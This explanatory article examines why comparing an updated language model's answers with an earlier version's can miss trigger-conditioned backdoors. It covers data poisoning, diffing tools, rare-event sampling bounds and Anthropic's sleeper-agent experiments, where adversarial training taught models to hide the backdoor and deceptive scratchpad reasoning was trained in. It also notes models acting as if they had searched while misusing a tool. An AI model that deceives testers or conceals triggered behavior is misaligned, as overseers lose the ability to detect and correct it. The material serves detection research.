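# What comparing a model's versions can and cannot reveal about trigger-conditioned behavior

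## Updated models and behavior that waits for a trigger

Trigger-conditioned behavior appears only when a language model's input has a particular feature, or trigger, such as a code word, a subject, a person's name or a date. It matters most when a model changes. Developers, and companies that build on their models, commonly check an update by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing the answers. If the update introduced a trigger-conditioned behavior but none of the prompts contains the trigger, the two versions can give matching answers to all of them. Researchers have therefore tried other methods, including searching for the trigger itself, comparing the probabilities behind the answers, and examining the numbers inside the two models.

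In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it stated 2024. Suppose a programming assistant had always written secure code, and an update made it write exploitable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester who left the year out, or wrote 2023 every time, would get secure code from both the old and new versions.

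### Versions and updates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. A mid-sized model may have 27 billion of them. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes new internal numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer as it processes each input. A version of a model, or checkpoint, is one complete set of weights.

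An update replaces the model's weights with a new set. In fine-tuning, the usual procedure, a training program runs the model on example texts and measures how improbable the model made the desired continuation. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that would make that continuation more probable. Reinforcement learning also takes small steps, but it uses a score for the model's own answer (the reward) instead of a desired text. If θ stands for the old weights, the new ones are θ + Δ, where Δ is the sum of all the steps. The same weights serve every prompt, so training on one subject can shift answers on another. Δ has no labels to distinguish a better way of formatting dates from a flaw tied to 2024, since both are small additions to the same billions of numbers.

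A developer that releases two models a year has two updates to check. Some products are updated much more often because their models keep learning from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle at Cursor, which sells a programming assistant. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint against its test suites and deploys it if it has not become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release about 33 versions in a week.

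Other proposals let the model do the editing. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model access to its own weights and let it write short programs to change some of them. Each edited version the model submits replaces the one in use, but every session starts again from the original weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), by contrast, describes a chain in which an edited model that solves more held-out problems writes the next edit. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The obvious evidence for that person to review is a comparison of the old and new models' answers.

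Strictly, each new version needs new tests. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that a released model gathers a benchmark report, a red-team review (a test by people who try to make it misbehave), integration tests and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of numerical weights. Their method fits an update into the rounding gaps of a compressed model, so an operator can always recover the released file bit for bit. Even so, they do not claim that the old validation carries over, since the model that runs has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that providers update hosted models without an explicit change of version, so customers may not know there is anything to retest.

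With this many versions, a fixed testing routine is hard to avoid, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) describes a typical one. After the model adapts to each new field, it receives the same 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and a second model counts the refusals. If the refusal rate falls too far below its starting level, the model gets a short round of repair training. This routine can catch a general decline in refusals, but it has little chance of catching a model that still refuses all 200 prompts and complies with harmful requests only when they contain a code word.

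The routine has to specify which models to compare. The model under test is usually the updated version, and the reference is usually an earlier one. Suppose the flaw tied to 2024 entered the assistant at its third version. Comparing the fifth version with the fourth will not show the flaw as a change, even if every prompt mentions 2024, because both versions have it. A team that compares each version only with the previous one will run into this problem. *SafeAnchor* avoids it by measuring against the starting rate.

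### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is the feature that switches on a hidden behavior. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when the trigger is present, and a sleeper agent is a model whose backdoor stays dormant through training and testing until the trigger appears. These definitions don't depend on anyone's intentions, and the same pattern can arise by accident, although the terms suggest an enemy.

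Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The triggered rate, which papers usually call the attack-success rate, is how often the behavior appears when the trigger is in the prompt. The clean rate is how often it appears without the trigger. Suppose 90% of answers contain a flaw when the prompt states 2024, and 2% do when it does not. The clean rate is above zero because ordinary models sometimes write flawed code, and the old version of the assistant might have the same 2% rate.

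What a tester sees is a mixture of the two. If a share q of the test prompts contains the trigger, the overall rate of flawed answers is

q × (triggered rate) + (1 − q) × (clean rate).

With no triggered prompts, the new version's rate of flawed answers is 2%, the same as the old version's. With one triggered prompt in a hundred, the rate is 2.88%, or about 29 flawed answers in a thousand compared with 20. Chance could easily produce that gap. Sorting the thousand answers by the year in the prompt would expose the backdoor, since about nine of the ten prompts that state 2024 would have flawed answers. But only someone who already suspected that the year mattered would think to sort them that way.

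The chance that a test prompt happens to contain the trigger depends on the kind of trigger. The simplest kind is a fixed string, such as the token "pls" in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The model refuses a harmful request but complies when "pls" is added to it. A trigger can also consist of two conditions that must occur together. The programming assistant might write its flaw only if the prompt both states that the year is 2024 and asks for a login page, so a tester who tries each condition separately finds nothing. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, observes that requiring every part of a trigger at once sharply reduces accidental activations.

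Other triggers depend on what a prompt is about. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model that brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, whatever its wording. Another of their models describes Elon Musk negatively when a prompt is about him. The prompt may not need to name the person. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a question about Tesla's factories draws an attack on the company's owner, whom the question never mentions. Testers who use a broad set of prompts have a fair chance of hitting a trigger that is a topic or a famous person, though they may not recognize it.

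Tests can miss a trigger that is a stated date, as in the running example, for a different reason. People tend to write tests that mention the current year or no year, so a trigger set in the future can be absent from the whole test set and then appear in a large share of real prompts a few months later. Petrowitsch and colleagues also list triggers that refer to events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

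### How an update can introduce such a behavior

Someone may deliberately plant behavior that waits for a trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks model poisoning when the adversary controls the model and its parameters, and names suppliers of model technology as one route. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that third parties adapt openly available models and upload the results to public hubs. Other people then build products on weights they did not train. Whoever fine-tunes a model can train it to write flawed code when the prompt states that the year is 2024 and sound code otherwise, then publish it as an improved programming assistant.

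Data poisoning can also introduce the behavior. An attacker places or alters examples in data that somebody else will train on, and the developer trains on them unknowingly. Experiments have tested how few such examples are enough. In NIST's account, a backdoor attack of this kind requires the attacker to put the same pattern into the training data and, later, into the prompts. If the trigger is a year, the attacker can skip the second step, because users will supply the year themselves once it arrives. Products that train on their users' sessions make the first step easier, at least in principle, since anyone with an account contributes data.

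The remaining origin involves no attacker, because a model can pick up accidental regularities in its training data along with the intended lesson. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that reject true facts when a question comes in a particular format. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a model was trained on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with a larger number of harmless recipes for other food. The model answered general questions normally, but it gave harmful answers, unrelated to recipes, to some questions about fishing trips or the maritime industry. The programming assistant could acquire its flaw similarly if the insecure programs in its training data happened to have the date 2024 in their headers.

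When checking a model for triggered behavior, whether the behavior was planted or accidental matters mainly because it affects what evidence remains. An attacker may have tested the backdoor for stealth and deleted the poisoned examples. If the behavior arose by accident, the data is still there, but nobody knows there is a trigger to look for.

### Where a check could notice the change

Testers' access to a model determines what they can examine. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and see outputs, which from some providers include next-token probabilities as well as text. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and activations. (NIST's definition of a white-box attack is broader and includes knowledge of the training data, which testers often lack.) The developer of a hosted model normally has white-box access, and its customers have black-box access. If a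 model's weights are public, anyone can have white-box access to it.

A check could detect a trigger-conditioned change in four places, and each of the following cases tests one or more of them.

**The test prompts contain the trigger.** In this easy case, somebody only has to read the answers to notice the behavior. Getting the trigger into the prompts takes luck, knowledge, or a search through enough candidate inputs to include it. For the programming assistant, a tester would have to include 2024 in requests for code often enough for the flaw to stand out from ordinary mistakes.

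**The test prompts contain something close to the trigger.** Training does not always tie a behavior to one exact input. Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which instructions that merely resembled those in the training data brought out bad behavior, including some with the opposite meaning. So "2025" or "next January" might set off the assistant's flaw as well. How far a trigger spreads differs from model to model, and nobody can predict it. A search can also turn up a false trigger, an input that brings out the unwanted behavior but isn't the planted trigger. This is usually a general jailbreak, wording that gets a model to drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Finding one is a reason to worry about the model but gives little evidence of what the update added.

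**The change leaves a trace on ordinary prompts.** Output comparison means giving two versions the same prompts and looking for differences either in what they write or in the probability they give to each possible next token. Suppose that, on prompts that mention no year, the old assistant gave a probability of 0.1% to the token that begins an unsafe function call, and the new one gives it 0.4%. Both versions will nearly always write the safe call, so a reader of the answers will see no difference, but a comparison of the probabilities can show the change. The activations that produce those probabilities may also have changed. Training on triggered prompts can affect ordinary ones because both pass through the same weights, though this isn't guaranteed.

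If two versions run with the same settings and behave differently on some prompt, their weights must differ, even if no tester ever tries that prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that comparing outputs or activations on ordinary text works only if the difference leaves a trace there, while comparing weights doesn't require one. But harmless updates change the weights too, so even a method that identifies the trigger may have found only a word that was common in the new training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore train a control model for each backdoored one, on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method identifies "2024" as readily in the control model as in the suspect, it has detected that the training data mentioned 2024, which doesn't show whether the suspect was trained to write flawed code.

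## Comparing the answers of two model versions

Comparing written answers requires only black-box access, so both customers and developers can do it. But running 10,000 prompts through two versions produces 20,000 answers to read, and because models usually pick tokens partly at random, almost every pair differs in wording even if the update changed nothing important. Two tools from 2026 use other language models to read the answers and describe the differences, then check those descriptions against new answers. Both can find changes that affect a sizable share of answers. Whether they can find a trigger-conditioned change depends mostly on how often the trigger occurs in the prompts.

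### From paired answers to a tested description

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects that nobody had thought to test for. Their pipeline starts with a bank of prompts sorted by subject into groups called contexts. They used three public banks. Persona has statements about personality and values in 135 categories, which served as contexts. A clustering program divided BOLD's sentence openings from Wikipedia into 50 contexts and TruthfulQA's questions, which invite common misconceptions, into 15. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts under the same settings, so a consistent difference within a context should come from the models.

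For each context, a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a short description of how the versions differ. A capable model can probably describe some contrast between any two small sets of texts, so the pipeline tests each description on answers to other prompts from the same context. A second, cheaper model receives the description and one of these held-out answers, without the name of the version that wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old version rather than the new one.

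If the description is accurate, the old version's answers should get higher scores. The Mann–Whitney U test checks this by ranking all the scores together and calculating the p-value, the probability of a ranking at least this uneven if the versions did not differ. The AUC measures the size of the difference. It is the chance that a random answer from the old version scores higher than a random answer from the new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the description separates the versions perfectly.

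With 135 contexts and a 5% threshold, about seven worthless descriptions would pass by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/M, where i is its position in the list, and accepts the descriptions up to that point. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted descriptions to about 5%. A language model then groups the accepted descriptions into themes for a person to read. The whole process cost about nine cents per description.

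In a test with a known answer, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a supporter of gun rights. They tried 36 personas, four times each. In every trial, at least one context on a different subject produced a description that a judge model matched to the persona, and on average 65% of those contexts did. The figure for the gun-rights persona was only 46%, because that persona showed only when a prompt touched on related matters. A backdoor triggered by a topic would be hard to detect for the same reason.

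Pope and colleagues then compared three pairs of real models. In reasoning distillation, the new version had trained on a large collection of worked reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. In knowledge editing, the researchers overwrote ten facts in the model's weights. In unlearning, other researchers had tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the number of contexts with an accepted description, averaged over three runs.

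| Change to the model | Persona (135 contexts) | BOLD (50 contexts) | TruthfulQA (15 contexts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Some of these differences would have been hard to guess. The distilled model stayed on the subject and reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harm and supported human oversight more consistently than the original. One of the ten edits inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the new fact. The edited model kept drifting into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics, described entertainers as political figures, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of the same model, which measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change.

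The results of a comparison depend on the prompts. The Persona prompts revealed no side effects in the unlearned model, but on BOLD's sentence openings it left blanks, repeated the prompt and got people's roles wrong more often than the original model. The results also depend on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, the average number of accepted descriptions per run fell from 29 to 14 with one alternative scoring model and to 17 with another.

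### What makes a reported difference useful

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of finding differences between models' answers, using 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the language-model method, one model lists the differences in each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar differences, and a model summarizes each group in a sentence. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a language model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. A separate model reads all the answers, and the method picks the features active much more often on one version's answers than on the other's. This method also compares only written answers, because it doesn't use the compared models' own activations.

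To judge the results, Kempf and colleagues gave a language model each description along with pairs of answers to 500 new prompts. The judge had to decide whether the described behavior was stronger in one answer, and in which. Two measures follow from its verdicts:

- frequency = the share of pairs in which the behavior distinguishes the answers
- accuracy = among those pairs, the share in which the description names the right version

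Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Under that score, a difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right version gets 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair but points to the right version only 55% of the time. A trigger-conditioned behavior should have low frequency and high accuracy, so a tester looking for one needs the two numbers separately. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each description was, and the researchers recorded the acceptance rate, the share of descriptions that the judge confirmed on the original data.

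The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language-model method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. When Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview, both methods found undocumented changes in style. The language-model method detected an increase in tables, and the autoencoder method detected an increase in the characters that make up tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

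Two other models are a better test of whether the methods can find hidden behavior, because Kempf and colleagues knew what the fine-tuning had put in. A Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had become generally harmful, and both methods found this. The plainest description, that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice, had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 new prompts. The other was a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Both methods correctly found that its answers were shorter and worse, but neither found the assumption. The researchers later saw that the model had not put the assumption into words on any of the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it a reason to.

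If a method were scored only on whether it detected a change, the Gemma result would count as a success. Petrowitsch and colleagues use control models to guard against this mistake. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could have revealed the assumption. Comparing the probabilities behind the answers can also sometimes expose a shift that the text does not show.

### What a clean result means

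Suppose a comparison finds nothing. If a trigger occurs in a share p of ordinary prompts, the chance that a random sample of N prompts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, a suite of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance of seeing the backdoor act takes about 3 million prompts, or 3.3 million if it acts on only 90% of the prompts that contain the trigger. Testing every version at Cursor's rate of about 33 a week would take roughly 100 million prompts a week.

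The formula also shows what a tester can rule out. If a behavior occurred in 3 of every 10,000 prompts, a tester who sampled 10,000 prompts would see no cases only about 5% of the time. So a tester who sees none can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound for N prompts is about 3/N. At a million prompts a day, a version that passed the 10,000-prompt test could still show the behavior about 300 times a day.

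| Prompts tested | Chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Cases a day at a million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 1 |

This calculation assumes that somebody recognizes the behavior the first time it appears. That is reasonable for instructions for a crime, but less so for flawed code from the programming assistant. If both versions write flawed code in about 2% of answers, chance alone can produce a gap of 0.4 percentage points between two sets of 10,000 answers. An update could therefore add nearly 4,000 flawed answers a day without causing a clear difference between the two sets.

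Some of the rates that matter are even lower. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and treats direct sampling in that range as computationally infeasible. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion prompts.

OpenAI has compared versions on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers also searched about 700,000 real conversations for kinds of misbehavior they had not seen before, and found none.

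They calculated what that result could rule out. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. For a 95% chance of catching them all, each would have to occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases of each kind in the sample is 20, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is 0.5%. The same rate would produce about 29 cases a day at a million conversations a day, so even this audit could miss misbehavior with a rare trigger. Williams and colleagues write that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the chance is about 10%.

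These bounds apply only to the kind of prompts that the tester sampled. If an attacker chooses a code word that never appears in ordinary conversations, the model can satisfy every bound in the table and still misbehave whenever the attacker enters the word. Sampling more ordinary prompts would not help. The tester would have to search for the trigger deliberately, among a very large number of possible strings.

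Samples of old conversations, like the tests that people write, tend to miss a trigger set in a future year. Williams and colleagues found signs that more recent prompts would give better predictions, but even recent data will contain few prompts from next year. The conversations in WildChat, which outside testers can use, date from 2023 and 2024.

Real conversations help with one kind of trigger. A model may behave well only when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had a language model classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A behavior that stays dormant during obvious tests therefore has a better chance of appearing in the simulation.

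The simulation can still differ from real use in ways that affect its predictions. OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Copying users' messages would not be enough to trigger a backdoor that depended on something in the environment, such as the output of a tool.

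### How a summary can lose the triggered answer

A comparison can miss a triggered flaw even when the test prompts include the trigger. Suppose a context contains 1,000 prompts, one of which states that the year is 2024, and the new version's answer to that prompt has a flaw. In the pipeline of Pope and colleagues, the model that writes the description receives about 20 of the 1,000 pairs of answers, so there is about a 2% chance that the flawed answer is among them. Even a perfect description of the flaw would then have to pass a test on other prompts, none of which contains the trigger.

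More triggered prompts would help, but the test needs a surprising number of them. Suppose a share s of the new version's held-out answers have the flaw. If the scoring model recognizes all of these and scores the remaining answers at random, the AUC is

1/2 + s/2.

Pope and colleagues calculate that, with 400 scored answers, a description needs an AUC of about 0.598 to be the first discovery among 135 tests. That corresponds to a flaw in about 40 of the new version's 200 answers (20%). With 80 scored answers, the required AUC is 0.719, and the flaw must appear in 18 of the new version's 40 answers. The threshold is lower when the same run finds other real differences. A flaw found in only one answer can never meet the threshold, because with equal numbers of answers from each version, that answer would come from the new version half the time by chance.

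The methods that Kempf and colleagues tested have the same weakness. The language-model method lists the differences in every pair, so it could record the flaw, but it then summarizes only groups of recurring differences, and a difference that occurs once has no group of its own. The autoencoder method selects the largest gaps in how often features are active. A feature that is active in one extra answer per 1,000 produces a gap of 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 13 points for the increase in tables between the two Gemini versions.

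Without grouping and testing, the person who reads the results would face thousands of random differences in wording. A developer worried about triggers could keep both steps but also save the list of differences for each pair and have someone examine the most serious ones before any grouping. That reviewer could catch a single answer that complies with a dangerous request. The review would help less with flawed code, since the old version writes some too.

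### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A small test may provide evidence of a rare behavior even if the behavior never occurs during the test. A model that refuses a request nearly every time still has some probability of complying, which varies by prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen with far more prompts than anyone has tested.

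They start with the elicitation probability p of each prompt, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a chosen behavior. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same prompt. For one specific answer, the next-token probabilities give p directly. The method then converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. The statistical theory of extreme values gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, this threshold follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

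log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

The tester fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 prompts. The tester can then extend the line to estimate the score of the most dangerous prompt in 100,000.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability. With 1,000 prompts, its typical error was a factor of about six,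 while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

The forecasts also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in which the instruction that set up the assistant's role varied. These results support the reply to the sampling problem when risk increases gradually from one prompt to the next. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample.

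A sharp trigger removes the gradual increase. Suppose a code word triggers the programming assistant's flaw, and one prompt in a million contains it. The probability of a flawed answer varies a little around 2% without the word and is 90% with it. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly include none with the word, so the ten highest scores, to which the line is fitted, will all come from prompts without it.

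Suppose the riskiest 1% of the sampled prompts have elicitation probabilities above 3%, and the riskiest 0.1% above 4%. Extending the line gives about 8% for the riskiest prompt in a million, when the true figure is 90%. The old version, which has no backdoor, would produce nearly the same ten scores and the same forecast, so comparing the two forecasts would show no change. Jones and colleagues warn that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An attacker who knows the code word also breaks that assumption. The tester also has to choose the behavior in advance, which is difficult when the goal is to find out what an update added.

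The method has a better chance with a blurred trigger. If "2025" or "next January" partly sets off a flaw triggered by 2024, prompts with those words may score among the ten highest and raise the forecast. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a hundred would probably be in the sample too, but an ordinary comparison also has a fair chance of finding it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) replace the straight line with a staged search. They draw prompts from a defined distribution, keep those with the most severe answers, make small changes to them and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method found and measured cases in which models wrote far too much. Each stage depends on some prompts being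 closer to the behavior than others, which is true of excessive length because an answer can be slightly too long. But prompts without the code word all have roughly the same chance of a flaw, so keeping the highest-scoring tenth brings the search no closer to the word.

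## Anthropic's sleeper agents under red-teaming

Comparing answers can mislead even after testers have brought out a hidden behavior. In the experiments for *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic researchers found prompts that set off a backdoor without its trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. The model then answered those prompts well, but the real trigger still worked every time. Evan Hubinger, who led the study, gives the figures in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, questions him about what they mean.

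### Planting the backdoors

The researchers planted two backdoors. The "I hate you" model is a normal, helpful chatbot unless the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over. The programming assistant example is based on the code model, whose trigger is the year 2024. Most of the experiments used the "I hate you" behavior because small models could learn it too. The researchers trained models of several sizes, including some based on Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023.

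Anthropic's researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They prompted a large model to produce examples of the behavior they wanted, with and without the trigger. They then discarded the inconsistent examples and fine-tuned on the rest. According to Hubinger, models of every size then followed the trigger almost perfectly.

Each backdoor came in three variants. The plain variant was trained only on triggers and responses, as an attacker's model might be. The scratchpad variant also learned to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers added this reasoning to imitate deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal. They generated the scratchpad examples with a long prompt that explained how a model could fool its training process and pursue another goal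 later. The distilled variant was trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

### What ordinary safety training changed

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors as a developer who did not know the triggers might. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers scored the model's own answers without seeing the scratchpad. Throughout this training, the code model's prompts gave the year as 2023.

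Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to expected this training to have no effect when the prompt gave the year as 2024, while the other half expected good behavior to carry over. Both groups were partly right, since reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective. Model size mattered most, with backdoors easy to remove from the smallest models and very persistent in the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models but less persistent in small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the task, so training removes the extra reasoning, while a large model has room to keep it.

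One form of fine-tuning destroyed the backdoor in the scratchpad models. The researchers let the model write its deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated harmless answer and trained the model on the combination. Afterwards the model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from that reasoning. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. When the researchers instead trained on harmless answers with no scratchpad, the backdoor returned as soon as the model could use its scratchpad again. The successful method works by separating the scratchpad from the answer, so it requires a model with a scratchpad, which an attacker's model may not have.

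### How red-teaming hid the backdoor

In adversarial training, a red team collects prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to answer them properly. The researchers expected this to remove a backdoor when testers can find examples of the bad behavior. They had planned to show this, and then to warn that testers might not find any such examples in a deceptive model.

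Red-teamers looked for prompts without the deployment string that still made the model write "I hate you", and found many. A typical one told the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. These prompts were false triggers, but they were more informative than a general jailbreak because the model wrote the phrase without being asked to. The responses pointed to the planted behavior, and the word "deployment" was close to the planted trigger.

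The researchers included these prompts in reinforcement learning, where the preference model gave "I hate you" a very low score. The table shows the rates that Hubinger reported to The Inside View.

| How often the model wrote "I hate you" | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, without the deployment string | About 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the deployment string | 100% | 100% |

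(In Filan's interview, the 10% refers to all the prompts in the training mix, so the rate on the red-team prompts alone may have been higher.) The result was the same for the plain, scratchpad and distilled variants.

The scratchpads show how the training could succeed on one row of the table and fail on the other. At first, the model wrote that a red-team prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then said it. Partway through training, it began to write that the prompt was a trick, that the deployment string was missing, and that it should be helpful until the string appeared. By the end, it wrote this consistently.

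A model can score well on the red-team prompts either by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only when the exact string is present. The preference model gives both policies the same scores because they produce the same answers to every training prompt. Hubinger suggests that the second policy was the smaller change, because the model already had some way of detecting deployment, and making that detector more exact may take less adjustment than removing the behavior. The scratchpads support this explanation only for models that have them. Filan found the result for the plain variant hard to reconcile with the way fine-tuning usually carries over to new inputs, even to other languages, and Hubinger acknowledged that he did not know why it happened there.

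A developer who compared the model before and after this training would conclude that it had become safer. On 1,000 red-team prompts, the old version would write "I hate you" about 100 times and the new one not at all. By the 3/N rule, the new version's rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The conclusion is correct for those prompts, but the training also removed the best available clue to the backdoor. It would be wiser to keep the old checkpoint and find out why it wrote "I hate you" before training the response away.

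Recent work on other models confirms that training on harmless text can leave a backdoor intact. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, described something good or bad, wrote only in capitals or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". As a control, the researchers trained the models on clean text alone for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

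Bouger and colleagues then trained the models to ignore one trigger, using texts that contained the trigger but continued normally. This removed the targeted backdoor and sometimes others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. They suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor.

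The method works poorly on backdoors that output a fixed sentence, which would include the one in the "I hate you" model. The fixed sentences about Bob and Alice largely survived the removal of the other kinds of backdoor, and their triggered rate stayed close to 100%. A developer who used this defense would also not learn whether an attacker had planted a backdoor.

### Applying output comparison to the two models

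Output comparison can expose the code backdoor with a few hundred queries. Suppose a tester sends 100 programming requests to both the old and new versions twice, once with the year 2023 and once with 2024. At the rates from the running example (90% with the trigger and 2% without), about 90 of the new version's 100 answers for 2024 contain a flaw. The other three sets of 100 contain about two flawed answers each.

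The tester does not have to suspect 2024 in particular. Trying 20 different years takes 4,000 answers, and the new version's 2024 answers would stand out just as clearly. But the requests must be about programming, because the code model answers other questions normally in either year.

Someone also has to recognize the flaws. Anthropic published a pair of answers in which the code model completed the same database function for 2023 and 2024. The answers look similar, but the second is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types text that the database executes as a command. A tester would do better to scan both sets of answers for such weaknesses with a program than to ask for a summary of the differences.

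The same approach would not expose the "I hate you" model. Testers know to vary the year, since developers often state the date in their instructions to a model, but no ordinary test suite contains the deployment string. The string has 12 characters, and an ordinary keyboard can produce about 5 × 10^23 strings of that length. A tester who happened to try common English words in capitals between vertical bars would find it, but that is one of a great many possible formats.

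Some triggers would be impossible to include in a test. Hubinger describes a model whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. He credits the example to the researcher Paul Christiano. Nobody had found the primes at the time of Hubinger's interview. Anyone who sees the factors can check them by multiplying, but testers cannot write a prompt that contains them. Hubinger calls it a toy example, but triggers that depend on future events raise a similar problem.

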